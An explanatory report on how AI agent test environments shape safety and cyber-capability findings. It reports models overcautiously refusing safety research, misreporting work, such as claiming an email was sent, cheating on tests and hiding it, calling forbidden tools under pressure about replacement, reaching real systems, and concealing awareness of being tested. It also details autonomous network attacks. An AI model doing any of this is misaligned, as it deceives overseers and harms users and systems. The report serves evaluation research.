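Human annotators had the same limitation. The validator's agreement with them was only 0.53 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while 17 combinations of judge and prompt ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. But when Gurram checked the 18 disagreements between the validator and the annotators against the correct tool results, the validator was right in 16, the annotators were right in none, and two were unclear. Only one person made this check, but eight of the disagreements were simple cases in which the agent had run no tool and described a plausible result.

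Fixed checks can be just as wrong if the stored answer is wrong. The stored list of correct calls contradicted the user's request in 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify. Scoring against that list would have cut average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%, so Gurram worked out the correct calls from the requests instead.

If an agent in a safety test falsely reports that it deleted the audit log, the evaluator should record the false report separately from any deletion and check the raw output for a deletion call that the harness dropped.

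### Choosing a forbidden tool that does nothing

Mocking a tool makes calls to it easy to record but raises doubts about what they mean. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,874 tasks in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (behaviour such as an AI system copying itself). Each task gives the agent a safe tool and a harmful one. The instructions say that both would complete the job, but they forbid the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do.

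The safe tool always returns an error, presented as a back-end fault. The agent then receives up to 12 increasingly forceful messages, for example about a deadline or its own replacement. A single call to the harmful tool at any point counts as misaligned and ends the run. The harmful tool takes no arguments, so a model can hardly get the call wrong, and the call doesn't show whether the model could do the harmful thing by itself.

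Scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 12 models averaged 46.9%, compared with 18.6% before any pressure messages. But an agent that gives up receives the next message, so it has up to 13 chances to fail.

Repetition could therefore explain part of the increase. GPT-4o's score rose from 4.7% to 46.1%, and 13 independent tries with a 4.7% chance each would give 46.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 3.7% to 77.8%, but the same calculation gives only 39%. Something else, presumably the pressure or the growing list of errors, must have had a large effect on that model.

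Calling a mocked tool named `force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access` arguably shows very little, because the tool does nothing and its name strongly suggests a test. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist at Anthropic, made a related criticism in an email quoted by Fanatical Futurist (2025), saying that most evaluations described as realistic "are very much not, and the LLMs know this". He is concerned that models behave well when they notice a test, which would make scores for harmful behaviour too low. A model could also treat an obvious test as a game in which the harmful tool hurts nobody, which would make the scores too high.

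To test the effect of tool names, Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tools innocent ones, such as `enable_direct_log_access_mode`, and kept the descriptions and warnings the same. The average score rose from 46.9% to 64.2%, and o4-mini's rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, so the original, alarming names had made the models look safer. The researchers think that models react to alarming words more than to the consequences of an action. Carlini's explanation also fits, because an alarming name might alert a model to the test, and we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

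If a model believes a tool is real, it has already made its choice when it writes the call, and nothing the tool does afterwards can change that. A mocked tool can therefore provide good evidence of propensity, though it provides little evidence of capability.

But this reply works only if the model believes the tool is real. When Sehwag and colleagues asked models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models said no in more than 99% of cases on average. The models could therefore identify the rule, but they may not have expected any real damage. The researchers suggest that sandboxes with real tools would be more realistic.

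### What the model believes about the action

A model can arguably attempt to delete a file that doesn't exist, say, an audit log. If its reasoning treats the log as real and it writes a call to delete it, the file's absence doesn't change what it was trying to do. If it writes that the log is obviously fake and then makes the same call, the call is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real log.

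A damaging call is still some evidence if the model believed it was in a simulation, because a model that does damage in simulations is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real system for one. Often the model's reasoning doesn't mention whether the system is real, and an evaluator can't tell from the call alone what the model believed. Experiments that change what a model believes about its environment can help with this.

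The agent's beliefs about safeguards also matter. If an agent knows that a person will review every deletion, its call is partly a request for permission, which it would not be if the agent expected the call to run immediately.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that a prompt was trying to manipulate it and resolved not to bypass security. It then requested four passwords and keys for live systems, reasoning that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The safeguard was on in that run and blocked the requests. There were no such controls in the runs without a safeguard, and the mocked tool would have returned the secrets.

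## What kinds of test environment are there, and what does each leave out?

Test environments differ in how far a model can follow up on its own action before it runs into something missing or false. For example, a mocked tool can give a model a password that doesn't work, and the model won't find out unless it tries to log in.

Take an agent that has to email a report to a colleague called Dana. It calls a `send_email` tool and then opens the sent folder to check. Here is what it might see in six kinds of environment, from the least real to the most:

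| Environment | Reply to the call | Sent folder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mocked reply | "Email sent", even if the address is wrong | A list the evaluator wrote earlier, without the new email |
| Tool emulated by a language model | A plausible confirmation | Probably the new email, among invented older ones |
| Simulated service that keeps state | A confirmation from a program that has stored the email | The new email, exactly as sent |
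| Real mail software in a sandbox | A confirmation from a mail server, or an error if the address doesn't exist | The new email, exactly as sent |
| Cyber range | The same, after the email has crossed a simulated company network | The new email, with a copy on another machine |
| Live internet | A confirmation from a real provider | The new email, which a real Dana may be reading |

The sent folder looks much the same in the last four rows. An agent could tell these environments apart only by checking something else, for example by waiting to see whether Dana replies.

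Fidelity is how closely a test environment matches the real one in the respects that affect the result. A fixed reply may be enough for a test that ends when the agent sends an email, but it is useless for testing what the agent does after finding out that it emailed the wrong person.

### Fixed replies

With a fixed reply, the harness looks up the tool's name and returns text that the evaluator wrote beforehand. This takes almost no compute, and every model gets the same reply, which makes comparisons easier. For example, the safe tool in PropensityBench always returned an error.

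The drawback is that the agent's actions change nothing. A message sent to a wrong address gets the same confirmation as one sent to the correct address, tool responses arrive immediately, and no recipient ever writes back. Agents that check their own work are the most likely to notice that the environment is simulated.

### Tools emulated by a language model

An emulated tool is a mocked tool whose results a second language model writes during the run. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) describes a typical design. For each call, the harness sends the second model the tool's description and argument schema, the call's arguments and the conversation so far. It then returns the second model's answer to the agent as if the tool had produced it.

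In 2023, Ruan and colleagues used this approach in ToolEmu, an emulated sandbox for finding risks in agents. An evaluator can add a tool by describing it, without writing the software behind it, but each tool call requires one extra call to a model.

A failure in an emulated environment is informative only if the real tool could have led to the same situation. Suppose the emulator generates an address book with two Danas and the agent emails the wrong one. The agent should have checked which Dana was meant, but the real address book might have contained only one.

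The emulator also has to infer the contents of the sent folder from the earlier text, because there is no actual mailbox, and it can leave out an email or change its subject line. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains models to simulate tools, therefore compares each simulated reply with the real one on format, facts that a grader can verify, consistency with earlier replies and whether it behaves like the real tool. A simulator may get the format right and still get the contents of a folder wrong.

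*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests simulators one step at a time. Each test item has a starting state and an action, and a program supplies the correct result. It also cites earlier research in which models predicted a program's behavior less accurately as the number of linked changes grew. A sent folder should therefore be easy to emulate after one email and much harder after forty, some of them since moved or deleted.

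Another way to measure fidelity is to check whether simulated tools change the verdict on a run. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had completed their tasks. It correctly identified 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It correctly identified 87.5% of failed runs in both cases.

The most direct check is to run the same tasks with simulated and real tools. Gurram did this with 80 tasks, comparing how often models invented results. The real tools were web search, a Python interpreter, a calculator and a limited set of files. Gurram decided in advance to treat the two versions as equivalent if the rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, allowing for chance. This check works only for tasks that are safe to run with real tools, but evaluators need simulation most for tasks that are unsafe to run that way.

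### Simulated services that keep state

A programmer can instead write a small version of the mail service, with a database behind it. Sending an email adds a record, deleting it removes the record, and the sent folder stays consistent however long the run lasts. But the programmer has to anticipate every function and error, which takes time.

Simulated tools can easily get errors wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compares coded simulators of 14 tools from the workplace app Lark with the real tools, using 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. For each recording, the researchers worked out the real service's state and set the simulator to match, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulator's logic.

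The stand-ins scored about three times as high as a baseline simulator on two measures of text similarity. The baseline gave generic error messages where Lark's server gives specific codes. An agent that needs those codes to correct its next call would do worse with the baseline than with Lark.

Even a perfect copy of a mail service leaves out the people who use it. The model's emails get no reply unless the evaluator writes one or has a language model play the recipient. An inbox that receives nothing for a simulated week could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

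### Real software in a sandbox

When a test environment runs real software, nobody has to write or simulate the tools' replies. *OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya and Wang, 2025) takes this approach in 356 tasks. The agent gets a real command line, file system, code interpreter and web browser inside an isolated container, along with local copies of services for sharing files, managing code and tracking issues. Language models still simulate the colleagues and customers it can message.

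A script checks each run for damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. A language model also reads the transcript and counts unsafe attempts that failed. The first two columns of figures below cover only runs in which the agent got far enough to face the risk:

| Model | Unsafe, according to the judge | Unsafe, according to the script | Never reached the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% |
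| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% |

The last column shows a drawback of realism. Agents got stuck on logins, websites and downloads, so more than 40% of the tasks provided no information about safety. Across all tasks, o3-mini behaved unsafely in about 41% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in about 31%. Simpler mocked tools would probably have let more runs reach the point where the agent could act unsafely. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would presumably get stuck less often.

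The script's figures differ surprisingly little between models. If both methods are accurate, the models differed a lot in how often they tried something unsafe but hardly at all in how often they caused damage. The judge may also have been too strict with some models. It certainly missed some damage, since for each model it rated 6% to 9% of runs safe when the script had found harm.

A sandbox contains only what someone put in it. An agent could notice, for example, that a file-sharing site holds six documents where a real company would have thousands, or that a link to any other website leads nowhere.

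### Cyber ranges and the live internet

A cyber range adds more machines and a network between them. Each machine runs real software, so a call returns real output, including delays and failures. The network takes more work to build and to reset after each run than a single sandbox does. A range may still lack the staff who would notice a strange email, the defenders who would respond to it and the ordinary traffic in which an attacker could hide.

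Tests on the live internet don't have to simulate anything, but the evaluator loses control over the consequences. UK AISI gave agents internet access in cyber tests because real attackers have it. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in a small number of runs used that access against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work after tightening its internet controls and adding monitoring during runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the behaviour further in simulated copies of the test.

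Live tests are also hard to repeat. A website may change between two runs, and Dana can't unread an email.

### Replaying real conversations

A realistic mail server doesn't help much if no user would make the request in the test, so OpenAI starts from real requests. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. Graders then count how often the new replies contain various kinds of misbehaviour.

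This gives OpenAI a forecast it can check after release. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the method beat a forecast of no change in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast in 8 of them.

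One forecast for GPT-5.4 underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast from simulation was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, traced such errors by simulating GPT-5.4 on conversations that users had already had with it. Because the model and the requests were the same, any difference from the real rates beyond chance had to come from the environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

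Agents are harder to simulate because one session can include hundreds of tool calls. Giving an unreleased model real tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore extended ToolEmu's approach and had a language model answer the calls. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, and gave the simulator four aids:

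- the original session, so that an identical call can get an identical reply
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable database of calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

If the agent emailed Dana, this simulator could look up the mail tool's earlier replies and the contents of the mailbox. It couldn't actually send the email, so it would have to keep track of it and add it when the agent opened the sent folder.

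To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the same opening with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

That result is impressive, but the researchers had improved the simulator over eight rounds using this kind of test, and a stronger model might still spot differences. They also say the original session helps less when the new model takes a different path from the old one. A new kind of misbehaviour could easily involve such a path, so the average may overstate how realistic the most important sessions are. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

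### Petri and the simulated AI company

For situations that are rare or haven't happened yet, evaluators have to invent the setting. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri automates this, and Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator first writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a scenario. A language model called the auditor then builds the scenario around the target, the model under test. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the target's system prompt, invent tools, send messages, make up the results of tool calls, and roll the conversation back to try something else. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript.

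In a Petri test, the auditor would write the request to email Dana, the mail tool's confirmation, the contents of the sent folder and Dana's reply. An evaluator can set this up in minutes, but the auditor has to keep many details consistent.

UK AISI wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, found that Petri's auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools or gave obviously fake replies. They replaced its improvised tools and system prompt with fixed ones that imitate an internal Anthropic version of Claude Code. To get the details right, they inspected the requests that the real Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, still wrote the tool results.

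The scenarios varied in the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the target model itself, and whether a user was present. The researchers found no clear sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some runs, but all the ones that people reviewed were false alarms.

Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the simulation. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice in the institute's own work, once when a researcher asked for help formatting the descriptions of these scenarios. This is a little evidence that the simulation wasn't the only cause of the refusals.

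### Could the models tell?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned this possibility without being asked. Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, and an early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning.

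A mention doesn't mean that the model was convinced. Many models suggested that the situation might not be real and then carried on as if it were. If Petri's auditor rolls the conversation back whenever the target becomes suspicious, the final version will also show less suspicion than the run as a whole. The figures above therefore average over all versions.

The researchers also showed the models a real session and a simulated one and asked them directly which was the test. The real sessions were Claude Code sessions from UK AISI staff. To make the simulated ones, the researchers had a language model summarise the tasks in the real sessions, then ran those tasks in the simulation. The early version of Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% correct, and most of the others did worse than chance.

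When the simulated session was a sabotage scenario, however, the models could usually pick it out, often because the stakes were so high. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, and use environment-driven awareness for suspicion caused by things like fake-looking tool results. They point out that models might be just as suspicious of a real high-stakes task, in which case the test could still be representative. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) offers some support for this, since Sonnet 4.5 rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions.

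Kissane and colleagues measured the "realism win rate" of Petri tests, the share of comparisons between a test and a real conversation in which a judge model picks the test as the real one. They used coding tasks designed to elicit cheating, where the model could edit the tests its code had to pass. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge flagged the setting as "too clean" less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had more to keep track of.

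The same resources barely helped in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, and the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the resources then raised it to 19.3%.

Newer models are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues ran the target inside the real Claude Code harness, or OpenAI's or Google's equivalent, while the auditor still controlled what the target saw. In coding scenarios, this raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. They also had a copy of the target criticise the auditor's drafts and choose the most realistic one, which raised the rate in a broader set of scenarios from 10% to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8.

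High stakes don't fully explain these low rates. When Ahlqvist and colleagues recreated ordinary coding sessions, the best single method still had a win rate below 20% for both models. In UK AISI's similar test, the early Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 62%, which corresponds to a win rate of 38%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sessions and prompts, but UK AISI's near-parity result probably doesn't hold for newer models.

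Counting only unprompted disclosures can understate how often models recognize that they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

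OpenAI's replayed chats were much harder to recognise as tests. When GPT-5.2 classified conversations one at a time, it labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional evaluations. Only the last reply in each simulated chat was new, so little distinguished it from a real one.

Making a scenario more realistic can also change what it tests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports that rewritten scenarios and a filter for implausible auditor messages together cut Claude models' awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. But the temptations in the scenarios also became less obvious, and some models missed them.

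Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a scenario in which the target is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. In the original version, the system prompt made this explicit, and every model refused to help. The more realistic version resembled an ordinary online shop, and Sonnet 4.6 searched for sellers and ranked them before recognising what it was doing. The added realism may have made the model less likely to suspect a test, but it also made the harm harder to recognise.

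Realistic scenarios also tended to be longer and to have more tools, which gave models more opportunities to misreport their work. In one, Opus 4.8 told a director it had sent a compliance notice to two people, but it had no email tool and had only written a file.

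## How does the environment change findings about dangerous capabilities?

In a capability evaluation, the model is supposed to try its best whether or not it thinks the scenario is real. The bigger risk is that the environment makes the task harder or easier than it would be in reality. A model may fail a hacking exercise because its machine ran out of memory, a tool was missing or the task was impossible as set. It may also succeed because nobody was defending the target, or because it found the answer on a public website. A company may release a model without the safeguards it needs if the score is too low, or restrict a model that poses little danger if the score is too high.

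### Memory and budget

Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of crashes, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's servers shut down a container as soon as it exceeded that amount, while the leaderboard's provider allows brief overruns. So two labs could follow the official limits and still run different tests.

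Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that measured the effect. The engineers kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and tried six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. These are the results for three of the six:

| | Strict limit | Three times the limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs lost to infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
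| Gain in success over the strict limit | | About 2 points | 6 points |

Up to three times the resource limit, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Success rose by less than the crash rate fell, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway, and the rise could easily be chance. Beyond that point, crashes fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, about 2 points must have come from runs where the model could now use approaches that hadn't worked before.

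One task, for example, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science software. Under the strict limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the AI model has written any code for the task. Other AI models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory.

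For comparing models, Anthropic recommends a resource limit high enough to prevent random crashes but not high enough to make the tasks easier. In this case, that was about three times the official limit. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups match. But when testing for a dangerous ability, the score with no resource limit is more informative, because an attacker can rent a bigger machine.

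The gain from memory also depends on the tasks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points.

Token budgets can have a large effect on measured capabilities. In a cyber range run by UK AISI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do. UK AISI has also found that raising token budgets changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

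### Broken tasks and leaked answers

A missing file, an unreliable service or an incorrect answer key can make a task impossible, so even a capable model fails it. OpenAI considers such faults common enough that evaluators should check for them routinely. Leaks, such as an answer file left in the environment or a project history that contains the finished fix, can let a model pass without solving the task.

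*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes problems that lowered some scores and inflated another in the same hacking lab, which has 15 machines and 27 flags. Eight of ten runs by Claude Opus 4.5 ended with at most one flag because connections dropped or tools hung. Its best run found eight. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to find 19 flags in one run, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 as legitimate.

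The researchers conclude that the model's ability mattered most in this lab. That is plausible, but the size of the gap between the models is unreliable. Had the researchers not checked the transcripts, they would have reported a lead of 11 flags instead of 6, and Opus 4.5 might have narrowed the gap further if all ten of its runs had worked.

Shortcuts can affect a headline figure just as much. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited the tests.

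UK AISI checked for cheating in its own cyber tests, counting any action outside the scope of the task. Every model it checked tried to cheat. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, so they don't show what share of the successes were false. The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and their reasoning often didn't mention it, so evaluators need to check what the models did.

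Old tasks can also leak through training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen material about the older flaws during training, but the newer ones may also be harder to exploit, so the 61-point gap can't be attributed to memorisation alone.

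An agent with internet access can look up answers during a run, which can inflate its score. Cutting off access prevents this but also removes manuals and software that a real attacker would have, so the test can then understate how dangerous the agent would be.

### From single exercises to a whole network

Capture-the-flag tasks usually test one skill at a time, and the agent knows that a solution exists. That knowledge helps, which is why Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in Project Naptime once the prompt mentioned a vulnerability. An attacker facing a real system doesn't know whether it has a vulnerability.

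In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved 73% of the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

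The model's score on single exercises would have been a poor predictor of this result. If the model had a 73% chance of success on each of the 32 steps and a single failure ended the run, it would finish about once in 24,000 attempts. To finish 30% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 96% per step. Many steps in the range were probably easier than an expert exercise, and the model could try again after a mistake.

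But the range had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm, so mistakes had unrealistically mild consequences. Against a network that nobody watches, an attacker with a 30% success rate could keep trying, and ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. If staff closed the way in after the first failed attempt, the attacker's chance would stay at 30% or less.

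UK AISI concluded that once someone had gained access to a network, the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Failures in a range also need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview didn't complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. The result therefore provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

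UK AISI reported that a newer version of the same model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 completions on The Last Ones could be due to chance. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before.

### A range with no planted way in

The Last Ones contained weaknesses put there for models to find, so success on it might show only that a model can solve a puzzle built to be solvable. UK AISI's Zero Energy range largely avoids this problem because it has stronger controls and no deliberate route through them. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design.

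The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Models had to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, and they received that objective and nothing else. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
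| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the two models could compromise a more secure network without human help. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its success rate is clearly high but may be below 100%, because a model with a true rate of 78% would succeed 12 times out of 12 about 5% of the time.

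Several conditions limit what this means for real networks. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what an ordinary customer can get the models to do. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the range ran automated protection on its machines but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. The institute had also turned off one set of Windows protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

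A setup error in the range's router also let the models reach protected internal machines without first taking over the outer ones, which was a better starting position than the institute had intended. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take control of a hardened network from a favourable position, but weak evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

Some other simplifications could make the test either easier or harder than a real attack. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations depend on. Real users and forgotten old systems can make an attacker's work easier, and the network had neither.

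None of this explains why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If it faced the same range, also without defenders, those conditions weren't enough to make the task easy. The comparison between the models is therefore more reliable than any prediction about a particular company's network.

### How hard is a "hardened" target?

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, seems to contradict the Zero Energy result. Irregular found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to "successful attacks against fully hardened targets". In UK AISI's test, the same model had compromised a hardened network in every completed run.

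Both findings may be correct, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Irregular's targets may have been harder, or its runs may have been shorter than the 42.6 hours that GPT-6 Astra typically needed in Zero Energy. The extra access in UK AISI's range may also have contributed to the difference.

The gap between models also depended on the environment. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and the newer GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. In Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol solved nothing and GPT-6 Astra solved everything. An evaluator who ran only the network attacks, which were easier, would have reported a small improvement.

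The models scored almost the same on Irregular's evasion exercises, with GPT-6 Astra at 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 51%. If these exercises measure how well a model avoids detection, they cover a skill that Zero Energy only partly tested, since it had automated protection but no staff to notice an intruder. Adding an alert security team might therefore reduce the newer models' advantage.

The distinction between simulated and real targets matters for OpenAI's "Critical" rating, the level above "High" in its framework for cyber risks. A model can reach it either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or by devising and carrying out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI thinks its results support the rating for both Astra models. The results fit the requirement about new strategies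 fairly well, but success in one simulated network can't show that a model would break into many real critical systems.

### Adding defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested the effect of defenders by running the same attacks with and without them. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks for an hour at a time. The defenders were also AI agents, with administrator access to the machines they protected. These are the flags captured when Opus 4.6 was the defender too:

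| Network | No defender | A defender on one machine | Defenders covering every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

In the larger network, the defenders got their zeros by blocking traffic until every server was unreachable. A company that did this would stop the attacker and also its own business. A fairer test would require the defenders to keep the network's ordinary services running, and would count an outage as a loss.

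A single defender made little difference in the larger network because the attacker could use other machines with the same weaknesses. The attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags in these less effective arrangements, which the paper leaves out of its headline range of 0 to 55% for attacks against defenders.

The researchers also used larger commercial ranges built for professional training. In a simulated company network, Opus 4.6 as defender cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. A smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster but made serious mistakes, including locking itself out, and lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. In a military scenario, defenders cut the number of compromised machines from 16 to none, though the network's existing protections helped.

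These defenders had a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and full knowledge of the network. Real staff should also know their own network, but they rarely get half an hour's warning of an attack. Some of the researchers also work for companies with a commercial interest in the results, including the one that developed the smaller defending model. The experiment still shows that the same attacker can capture everything or nothing depending on the defence, so a success rate from an undefended range is not a substitute for one from a defended network.

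### Do simulated networks overstate the danger?

The argument that test environments overstate dangerous capabilities rests mainly on their lack of defenders. But real organisations vary widely in how well they defend themselves, as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found when its human testers attacked two critical-infrastructure organisations at the same time. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation took three groups of affected machines off the network within 10, 2 and 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) likewise reports that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

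A range without defenders would have been a fairly good model of the organisation that never responded. It is harder to say how well it would have modelled the other organisation, whose staff would have had many chances to interrupt an attack that took 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median time in Zero Energy. But CISA's testers eventually took over the whole Windows network at both organisations, so a quick response to the first intrusion didn't stop them.

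CISA's testers also first got into one organisation through default passwords and deceptive emails. This makes the router error in Zero Energy somewhat less reassuring. The models skipped the outer defences in the simulation, but a real attacker may get past those defences easily, or may have a human accomplice who has already done so.

UK AISI tested models on a more realistic target by having them look for flaws in its own cloud platform. The models worked on a staging copy, which had the same defences and detection systems as the real platform but no real data. Nobody had planted any weaknesses. UK AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how an autonomous agent started with an ordinary researcher's access and found a way to reach data it shouldn't have been able to read. The attack combined five steps, and one model found it for less than £150 in tokens.

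A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it as suspicious, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. The models could therefore exploit real mistakes in a defended system, but good monitoring could detect part of what they did. In a live attack, the outcome would have depended on how quickly someone acted on those alerts.

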